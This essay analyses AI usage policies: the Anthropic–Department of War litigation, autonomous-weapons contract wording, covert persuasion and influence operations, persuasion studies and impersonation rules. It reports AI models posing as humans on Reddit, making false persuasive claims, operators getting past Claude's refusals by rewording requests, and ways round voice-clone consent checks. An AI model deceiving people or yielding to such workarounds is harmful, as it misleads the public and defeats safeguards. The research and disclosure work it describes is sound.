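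The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the conduct of an active war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the department. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

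Katsas's concern is about the model's behaviour, but the contract dispute was about a usage policy. Deleting the two limits from the contract would not have made Claude less likely to refuse an order. The government did have an example of unwanted refusals from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. But those refusals had nothing to do with the two limits, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. They justify testing a model thoroughly before a war more than they justify treating its maker as an adversary.

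Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet ruled on the petition when he wrote on 20 November.

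By the start of December 2026, the litigation had produced a split result. The department may exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 act, but Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and with military contractors' civilian operations. Neither outcome is final, and the government's appeal against an earlier injunction by Lin was also still open in October.

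### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The phrase "any lawful use" matters more because American law does not clearly limit autonomous weapons. No federal statute bans them. The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an internal policy first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. One example is a missile that steers itself towards a ship an operator chose.

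Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not set a fixed level. The US government said at United Nations talks in 2018 that the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the task and the surroundings. It also said that people can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding beforehand where, when and why to use a weapon.

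A warship may carry a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot, so the crew instead decides when to switch the gun on. Few people object, because the gun defends the ship against objects that are plainly missiles. The same reasoning is harder to accept for a drone that searches a town for armed men. It might have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer with a shovel, and a commander can't make that distinction in advance by limiting the area the drone searches.

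The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. These controls are substantial, but the department wrote them and can change them. A contract that permits every lawful use therefore lets the customer set much of the limit on autonomous weapons.

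### OpenAI's agreement with the department

OpenAI presented its deal as an answer to this problem in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026. The company listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. It claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

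The contract language OpenAI published is more qualified than the red lines. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but provides that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The restriction does not apply where none of these requires human control.

Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human *judgment*, and the US government has distinguished judgment from control. A government lawyer could therefore argue that department policy never requires "human control" over an autonomous weapon, so the contract's restriction never applies. OpenAI would presumably reply that both sides meant the directive's standard. Even if that reading prevailed, the contract would forbid only what the department already forbids itself.

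OpenAI also said that later policy changes would not weaken the agreement, because it refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text supports this only in part. The sentence on testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control has no date and could just as well refer to whatever policy is in force when someone uses the system. Other parts of the contract may settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

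OpenAI's practical safeguards are stronger than this wording. Its models run only in the cloud, and it doesn't supply them for "edge devices", meaning computers on the drone or vehicle itself. OpenAI keeps control of its safety systems, can run and update classifiers that look for violations, and involves staff with security clearances. Its wording is weaker than Anthropic's flat contractual ban, but OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach because Anthropic had no way of checking compliance.

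The cloud arrangement rules out only some autonomous weapons, although OpenAI concludes that it rules out all of them. A drone that must work while the enemy jams its radio needs its computer on board, but one with a good connection could receive its targets from a model in a data centre, as the rifle in the 2025 videos received its orders. A cloud model could also produce a list of targets for other software to attack. OpenAI has to rely on its monitoring to prevent these uses.

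OpenAI obtained additional wording on surveillance on 2 March. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", and the ban covers deliberate tracking with data bought from commercial brokers. This addresses a large part of Amodei's concern about the law. But he had also warned the department that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, which a ban on intentional surveillance doesn't cover. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

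OpenAI opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

### Whether the July principles match the red line

In July 2026 OpenAI published the principles it applies to all its national security and law enforcement work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) restates the February restriction as "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and calls it consistent with the new principles.

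The principles, which OpenAI issued as a separate document, are more permissive. They rule out systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". Appropriate judgment requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area and the duration, but it "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate substantial parts of it need closer scrutiny.

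Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for two hours and destroy any mobile radar they find. Nobody approves the individual strikes. The commander wants an OpenAI model to decide which vehicles are radars and assign drones to them.

| Text | Whether the model may direct the drones |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's red line, as summarised in February and July | No, because the drones select and attack targets by themselves |
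| OpenAI's contract, as published | Yes, unless law, regulation or department policy requires human control here |
| OpenAI's July principles | Possibly, after closer scrutiny, because a human has set the target type, area and duration |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, after the required review and testing, if the commander's judgment is appropriate |

The red line and the principles are consistent only if "autonomous weapons" in the red line means weapons that nobody has properly constrained. The department's own definition is wider and includes these drones. The published contract doesn't resolve the conflict. A company can promise one customer stricter limits than its general principles require, but this contract isn't stricter, because it depends on the department's policy, which closely resembles the July principles. The red line is best read as a slogan for a more complicated position, and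 anyone who relies on it alone will expect stricter limits than actually apply.

The principles still go beyond the law in one useful respect, because OpenAI says it will consider whether a system "enables real and appropriate human judgment", not just whether a human is nominally present. It acknowledges that human reviewers may defer to a system or lack time to assess it. The usage policy's rule on human review has no comparable standard for hospitals or banks. OpenAI also rejects any fixed line between offensive and defensive operations, which makes its 2024 defence of the Anduril project look dated.

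### The terms Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth's January order applies to every company that sells AI services to the department, so Google and xAI faced the same demand. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026, before Anthropic's deadline expired. In April, Google reportedly agreed to allow classified use of its AI for any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations.

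If the reports are right, Google's wording has the same weakness as OpenAI's. The department decides what oversight is "appropriate", and a statement of what a system is "intended for" is weaker than a promise not to use it in certain ways. Neither company has published its contract, so outsiders can't check whether other clauses add to these limits or weaken them.

### Whether companies or governments should set the limit

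Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, decisions about weapons belong with a president, whom voters can remove for misusing them, rather than with Dario Amodei, whom they can't. He also argues that a supplier's restrictions can be dangerous even if it doesn't intend sabotage, because officers may not know during an operation whether the software will do what they need.

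Someone who supports Anthropic's limits could still accept this argument. A different company might refuse to let its models help defend an ally it disapproved of, or might change its terms after the army had retrained thousands of people on its product. People who welcome a corporate veto on autonomous weapons would also have to let executives they trust less have the same power.

Anthropic's reply rests partly on its experience of how its model fails. Amodei told the department that his proposals came from this experience, not from second-guessing how it conducts operations. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer can tell an air force not to fly a plane above a certain speed without taking over its operations. The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection was about reliability. It works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic feared that Claude would be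 capable of the work and that the law would allow it. That objection is a political judgment, in which Anthropic has no special expertise.

The company has a better answer on surveillance, which is that sellers may choose what they sell. Both sides accept this in principle. Thayer says that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei offered to help the department replace Claude. The two sides still disagree about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. Ending the contract would have given the department full control over its own weapons. Ordering contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic added nothing to that control and gave the next company much more to lose by refusing.

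Describing the choice as one between a company and "an elected government" is also misleading. Voters elect Congress as well as the president, and Congress has passed no law on when a machine may select a human target. Under "any lawful use", the limit comes largely from a directive that the secretary can change. Someone who wants democratic control over autonomous weapons has good reason to doubt Amodei's authority to set the rule, but has as much reason to be uneasy about leaving it to the official who wants to use the weapons.

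OpenAI says it wants legislation on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In August it promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to public bodies that oversee the use of AI in national security, according to *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026). Better-equipped inspectors would help, though it is a little awkward for a supplier to fund the training of people who oversee its customer. A defence spending bill in Congress would prohibit the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The bill would protect companies that refuse terms in future, but it wouldn't limit any weapon.

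International law may eventually regulate autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules, The Science Diplomat reported that month. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

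## Covert persuasion and manipulation

All major AI developers allow persuasion but prohibit certain means of it, mainly lying to people, hiding who is addressing them, and exploiting a vulnerability such as age or poverty. A charity may use Claude to write an appeal for donations, and a doctor may ask ChatGPT how to persuade a patient to stop smoking. OpenAI also bans mass political campaigning, even by people who are open about who they are.

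### Why developers prohibit deception and not persuasion

The usual argument against covert persuasion is that people can't defend themselves against persuasion they don't recognise. Someone who knows that a mining company paid for an article about its mine will read it sceptically. If the same article appears in what looks like an independent local paper, it can mislead readers even if every sentence is true, because they have no reason to be sceptical. Exploiting a weakness is wrong for a different reason. A recently widowed man may know that a chatbot is selling him a funeral plan and still be in no state to refuse.

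A ban on persuasion would also be unworkable, since even a neutral explanation of how vaccines work persuades some people to get vaccinated. But developers have not said exactly where persuasion becomes manipulation. OpenAI forbids using its services to "manipulate or deceive people" but does not define either word. Google has no rule against manipulation itself. It forbids facilitating misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices, but only where the aim is to deceive.

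Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. One common definition is influence that bypasses a person's reason. A casino app that times its offers for when a gambler is losing fits this definition. A charity's photograph of a hungry child is harder to classify, because it works through emotion, but pity is a reasonable response to hunger.

Hidden authorship can be harmless too. A minister who reads out a speech drafted by Claude deceives nobody about whose views it expresses. The case is harder when a trade association has Claude write 500 different letters to the minister for 500 real members to sign. The members agree with their letters, so the association isn't exaggerating how many people hold the view, but the variety makes an organised campaign look spontaneous. Anthropic forbids intentionally concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence officials, so the association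 may comply only if it discloses that it organised the letters.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another odd case, in which accounts posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The encouragement was fake, but the influencer may have been sincere, and viewers knew whose opinions they were hearing.

### Anthropic's rules on deceptive campaigns

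Anthropic's November 2026 policy has a new section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", which covers both commercial and political deception. Most of what it covers was already prohibited under separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic merged these rules after finding state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites.

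To see how the rules fit together, imagine a construction company that wants a town to approve a stadium.

- It has Claude invent forty residents who post in favour of the stadium. This breaks the rule on fake personas, which also covers fake reviews.
- It pays for a leaflet signed "Friends of the Riverside" and leaves its own name off. This breaks the rule on hidden sponsorship.
- It runs the same story on five "local news" sites that it secretly owns. This breaks the rule on distributing content through ostensibly independent outlets.
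- It fills those sites with articles that appear to confirm one another's job forecasts, so that a chatbot will repeat the forecasts to anyone who asks about the stadium. This breaks the rule on manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems use.

An agency that uses Claude to build the software behind the forty accounts breaks the policy even if it never posts anything, and so does an agency that only markets the service. But if the construction company puts its own name on everything, it can be as one-sided as it likes, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the facts.

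The rule on AI sources responds to a fairly new problem. When a chatbot searches the web, several sites making the same claim can look like independent confirmation. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, studied the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, whose nearly 300 sites published 6.3 million articles in 2025 repeating 115 false claims. Claude seems to have resisted this fairly well, citing the network to advance a falsehood only twice in seven of NewsGuard's audits. Anthropic's rule can protect Claude from such a network only if the network's operators use Claude themselves; otherwise, Claude's defence depends on how well it judges its sources.

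This rule still allows ordinary marketing. A mattress company may rewrite its website so that chatbots quote it more often, because the website is openly the company's own. It may not set up ten supposedly independent mattress review sites for the same purpose.

### Manipulative techniques and the EU's Article 5

Anthropic bans manipulation in a different section, on fraudulent and predatory practices. It forbids anyone to build or support a product that uses "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The section also bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, for example because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

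Both items closely resemble prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act that have applied since 2 February 2025. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made, and that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, with a similar requirement of significant harm. A company that breaks either prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

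Article 5 covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, so it does not require an intention to cause harm. But it is much narrower than Anthropic's rule, which does not require any harm. For example, a companion app might tell a lonely woman, whenever she tries to log off, that it will be heartbroken. If the app runs on Claude, its maker may well be breaking Anthropic's policy. Under Article 5, a regulator would also have to show that the likely harm was significant. An extra hour of chat would hardly count, but spending her savings on virtual gifts might.

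Article 5 is poorly suited to political manipulation. A fake news site may trick someone into voting for a different party, but it is hard to say that this voter has suffered significant harm, even if the country has. Laws on elections and political advertising have to deal with most such cases.

### Opposite rules on political campaigns

Anthropic and OpenAI once had similar rules on politics. Anthropic (2024) prohibited lobbying and promoting candidates or parties. In 2025, Anthropic narrowed these restrictions after users complained that the rules obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing. It still prohibited voter targeting and uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes. In November 2026 it also removed the rule on targeting, which had barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" (quoted in Rijo).

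Anthropic's remaining election rules concern deception, intimidation and disruption. Users may not spread false information about candidates or voting procedures, fake an endorsement, interfere with vote counting, or scare people away from the polls. They may send automated messages to voters on a large scale but may not hide that the messages are artificial.

OpenAI has kept its ban on campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers everyone, not only official campaigns, and *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) applies it to images and video. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for work such as research, internal memos and speeches that a person will deliver.

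The table shows what this means for a school board candidate who is honest about her identity and her opponent's record.

| What she wants the model to do | OpenAI | Anthropic until 11 November 2026 | Anthropic now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech that she will give | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write a campaign email to 6,000 parents | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Decide which parent should get which message | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
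| Answer voters' questions as a chatbot on her website | Prohibited | Allowed, if it discloses that it is AI | The same |

OpenAI prohibits segmented messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". This is unusual, since OpenAI accepts human review as a sufficient safeguard for automated decisions about housing and medical care.

After Anthropic's change, campaigns still face limits on their use of personal data. The candidate breaks no obvious rule by sorting parents by their children's ages, using a list the parents gave her for that purpose. But if she has Claude follow each parent's social media posts without consent to work out what worries them, she probably breaks Anthropic's separate ban on tracking people's online activities.

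OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Its rule is also easier to enforce than Anthropic's, because a request for 6,000 versions of a campaign email is visible in the conversation, while a hidden sponsor usually isn't. The main drawback is that the ban hurts honest campaigns with little money. An incumbent can pay staff to write the emails, but a challenger with no staff may have to send one generic message or none.

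### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments so far suggest that chatbots persuade people mostly by giving them a lot of information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again.

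Two methods made the models much more persuasive. Post-training, here meaning further training of a finished model to persuade, increased the effect by up to 51 percent. Prompting the model to use a particular strategy increased it by up to 27 percent, and the best strategy was to supply facts and evidence. These increases are relative, so a model that had moved opinion by 10 points would move it by up to about 15 points with post-training or 13 with prompting. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than a percentage point.

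Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by the models and found that the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. For instance, when they told GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. This seems to happen because a model that has to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

Experiments with voters support the same conclusion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), people talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. In the American experiment, with about 2,300 participants, a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier American elections.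 In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The models relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of which were false, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

These results weaken the argument that people can defend themselves against persuasion they recognise. The voters knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds. Disclosure may still be worth requiring, since people have a right to know who is trying to influence them, but it is a weaker safeguard than the policies seem to imply. A ban on "subliminal" techniques would not have stopped these models either. The rules against false political information come closer to doing so, but a campaign volunteer who asks for the strongest case for a candidate may not know that the model is making some of it up.

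The findings on personal data make Anthropic's decision to allow vote targeting look less risky, but they don't settle the matter. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a model argues better when given information about the person. A campaign also uses personal data to decide whom to contact and on which issue, and that choice may matter more. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, whereas most voters would end the conversation.

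Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not consented. They had AI models post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as humans, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. To personalise some comments, another model guessed the reader's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. Users on the forum can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and that personalised comments did barely better than generic ones.

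The forum's rules required people to disclose AI comments. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers' instructions to them falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. A model can't check such a statement, so its training can't guarantee that its user complies with the policy. The figures should be read with some caution, because the researchers compared their comments with ordinary ones instead of using a proper human control group, and a delta is awarded publicly and may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

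### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk. From 2023, its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for before releasing a model, included persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The top of the scale was a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, the model's highest rating in any of the four categories.

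In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its *Model Spec*, its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

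The decision makes sense by those criteria, because persuasion usually works slowly and the deaths caused by a stolen election are hard to count. But OpenAI chose the criteria, and a democracy might regard covert manipulation of its voters as severe even if nobody dies. The decision also moved the main safeguard from before a model's release to after it. With a usage policy, OpenAI can stop a campaign only after somebody has started it, whereas a test before release can lead the company to change the model. Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks.

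### Whether models attempt harmful persuasion

A persuasive model is less dangerous if it refuses to argue for harmful positions. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal and colleagues (2025) used the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure whether models refuse. They instructed one model to change another's mind about a topic over several turns, and a third model judged whether each message was a real attempt to persuade. The 600 topics ranged from facts to conspiracy theories to serious violence. Because the target was also a model, the researchers could test topics such as joining a terrorist group without the risk of persuading a real person.

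Many of the models, both open and closed, often attempted persuasion even on harmful topics, and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's safety training) made some of them more likely to do so. The test counts attempts, not successes, so a model that argues weakly for trafficking scores as badly as one that argues well. A 2026 follow-up by the same group reportedly found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor.

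Anthropic tests its models against its election rules. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent. A harder test simulated conversations in which someone builds an influence operation step by step. Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent.

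The lower scores are more informative, because real operators rarely announce what they are doing in a single message. They can also try again. If a model complies in 6 percent of conversations, twenty independent attempts give an operator about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds monitoring once a model is in use, partly for this reason.

Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With their safeguards and training in place, the latest models at the time refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that even these two would need substantial human direction. Those models date from the spring of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

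### Two operations that developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI publish accounts of influence operations they have found on their services. They measure the operations' reach with the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. The scale runs from Category One, a single community on one platform, to Category Six. It does not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) traces a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant. Its software required each article in a fixed format, with an exact length and several internal links, so that the sites could publish automatically and rank higher in search results. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20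 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories.

The network had no consistent politics and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, which suggests that it was serving paying customers. Its 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo mostly supported that country's government in its dispute with Rwanda, but Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned them. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the dispute within three minutes of each other, which revealed that they were connected.

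Most of the articles drew little visible response, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two, meaning it reached several platforms but did not spread beyond its own network. The company attributes this to early disruption. But the network had been publishing for more than two months before the period covered by Anthropic's report, so it may also have failed because few people wanted to read it.

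OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a second case, in which people very likely in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an address in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

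The operators used ChatGPT for only a small part of the operation. They had it write social media posts and comments, mostly in English, and told it to hide any sign that the writers were Russian. Typical posts got few views, but Telegram channels linked to the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. When OpenAI banned the accounts, the operators lost a tool for writing posts but kept the website and the channels.

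Most of the operations in Anthropic's report reached few real people, and the exceptions used established media. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude turn pro-Russian talking points into material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that broadcast it daily. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, two levels above the 70-website French network. An operation seems to gain more from a radio station that listeners already trust than from thousands of articles that nobody has a reason to visit.

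Claude refused some of what these operators wanted, but this did not always stop them. In the Central African case, Claude would not name real individuals as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. In another case, a Turkish company used Claude to build an election manipulation platform for Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts and voter profiles for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. When Claude objected to a request, the company's staff negotiated milder wording and carried on. Anthropic's policy no longer prohibits voter targeting alone, but it still prohibits this platform because of the fake accounts.

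### Election misuse in ordinary conversations

These cases are the most notable ones Anthropic found, so they are weak evidence of how common such misuse is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives rates from an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week before the campaign's final stretch. In the United States, about 5.75 percent of conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of conversations, and about 0.002 percent involved requests that broke Anthropic's election rules.

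If that last figure refers to the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, or roughly one in 250 of those about elections. With so few, the true overall rate could easily be double or half that figure, but it would still be tiny.

However, the percentage is a poor measure of harm. It counts conversations in the consumer app, but a company that wants to publish thousands of articles would more likely connect its own software to Claude. It also gives a student who asks for one fake quotation the same weight as an operator who sets up a network. And a request for a news story about Rwanda looks ordinary unless Anthropic knows that 70 fake newspapers will print it.

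Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day, about 10 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5 percent concerned elections or voting, ten times the earlier share. Anthropic reported that misuse remained rare. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. These contests also get the least news coverage. A few fake local sites might supply most of what a chatbot finds about a candidate for county judge, though they would have little effect on what it finds about a candidate for president.

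## Impersonating a real person, a professional or a human being

A chatbot that phones a patient and says "this is Dr Alice Moore" may be falsely claiming to be Moore, to be a doctor and to be human. Developers tend to call all three claims "impersonation", but they need different remedies. Moore can let a company copy her voice, but her consent doesn't give its chatbot a medical licence or protect a patient who believes she is on the line.

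### Consent, confusion and intent

OpenAI's rule on copying a person depends on consent and on whether the copy could confuse people, while Google's depends on disclosure and intent to deceive. Anthropic's rule, which doesn't mention consent, also depends on the user's purpose. It forbids impersonating real people or organisations "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", and it exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

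| Use | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled parody of a prime minister, made without her consent | Allowed, since the label prevents confusion | Allowed | Allowed |
| A realistic, unlabelled clip of a colleague singing, made for friends who know the joke | Probably prohibited, because it could fool people if it spreads | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| An actor's voice, copied with her consent, in calls to fans who think she is speaking live | Allowed by the likeness rule, but probably prohibited as deceit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

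A consent test protects the person copied but not the person listening, as the actor's calls show. An intent test has the opposite weakness. Google's rule on impersonation doesn't prohibit the clip if nobody meant to fool anyone, even if the colleague hates it.

OpenAI's service terms are stricter. Customers may not use a photo they give a model to reproduce anyone's likeness "without express consent and all necessary rights", even if nobody could mistake the result for the real person. A cartoonist who uploads a press photo of the prime minister and asks for a caricature therefore seems to break the terms, while one who only types the prime minister's name does not. OpenAI has been more permissive with its image generator. In March 2025 it began letting the generator depict adult public figures unless they opted out, which puts the burden of objecting on the person depicted.

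Google's rule expressly covers the dead. OpenAI's doesn't specify who can consent for them, which soon caused trouble with its video generator, Sora 2. When Sora 2 was released in autumn 2025, OpenAI blocked videos of living public figures who hadn't agreed to appear but allowed videos of historical figures. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and within weeks OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request.

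None of the three companies has a general rule against imitating someone's style. A user may ask for a story in the style of a living novelist, and copyright generally protects particular works rather than styles. Publishing the story as the novelist's own lost work would break Anthropic's rule on false attribution. OpenAI went further than its policy in 2025, when it made its image generator refuse requests to copy a living artist's style. Voices get more legal protection than styles because a voice, like a face, identifies its owner. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for example, protects people against unauthorised copies of their voices.

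Where OpenAI requires consent, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a business that publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, at the latest when someone first sees or hears it. Evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deepfake may also show a person who could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented nurse can need a label. People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity are exempt.

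### How products check consent

A consent rule needs some way to establish that the person agreed. If a man wanted to clone his sister's voice from her podcast without telling her, a careful product would make that difficult in several ways.

1. It asks for a recording of a set consent statement. Google's cloud service for custom voices, for example, has the speaker state that she owns the voice and agrees to a synthetic copy. The podcast is unlikely to contain that sentence.
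2. Software compares the statement with the podcast. It converts each recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, measures how similar the two lists are, and accepts the pair only above a threshold. If the brother reads the statement himself, the voices should not match.
3. A stricter product shows a new text and gives the speaker only a short time to read it, so that he can't splice the words together from old episodes.
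4. The product compares the voice with a list of blocked voices, usually those of politicians and celebrities.
5. It marks whatever the clone says. A watermark is a pattern in the sound that people can't hear but a detector can find. Provenance data is a signed record, attached to the file, of how someone made it.

If the threshold for matching voices is too high, the product rejects a woman with a cold who wants to clone her own voice, but lowering it too far may let in a relative who sounds like her. More seriously, the brother can first clone his sister's voice with a laxer product and then use the clone to read the consent statement. The blocked list won't protect her either, because she isn't famous.

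Watermarks and provenance data help people recognise or trace a fake after someone has made it, but only if the mark survives and somebody looks for it. They do not check consent. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports OpenAI's statement that every Sora video carried visible and invisible signals and provenance data in the industry's C2PA format. But when *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers it was artificial, and it did so in the video's description.

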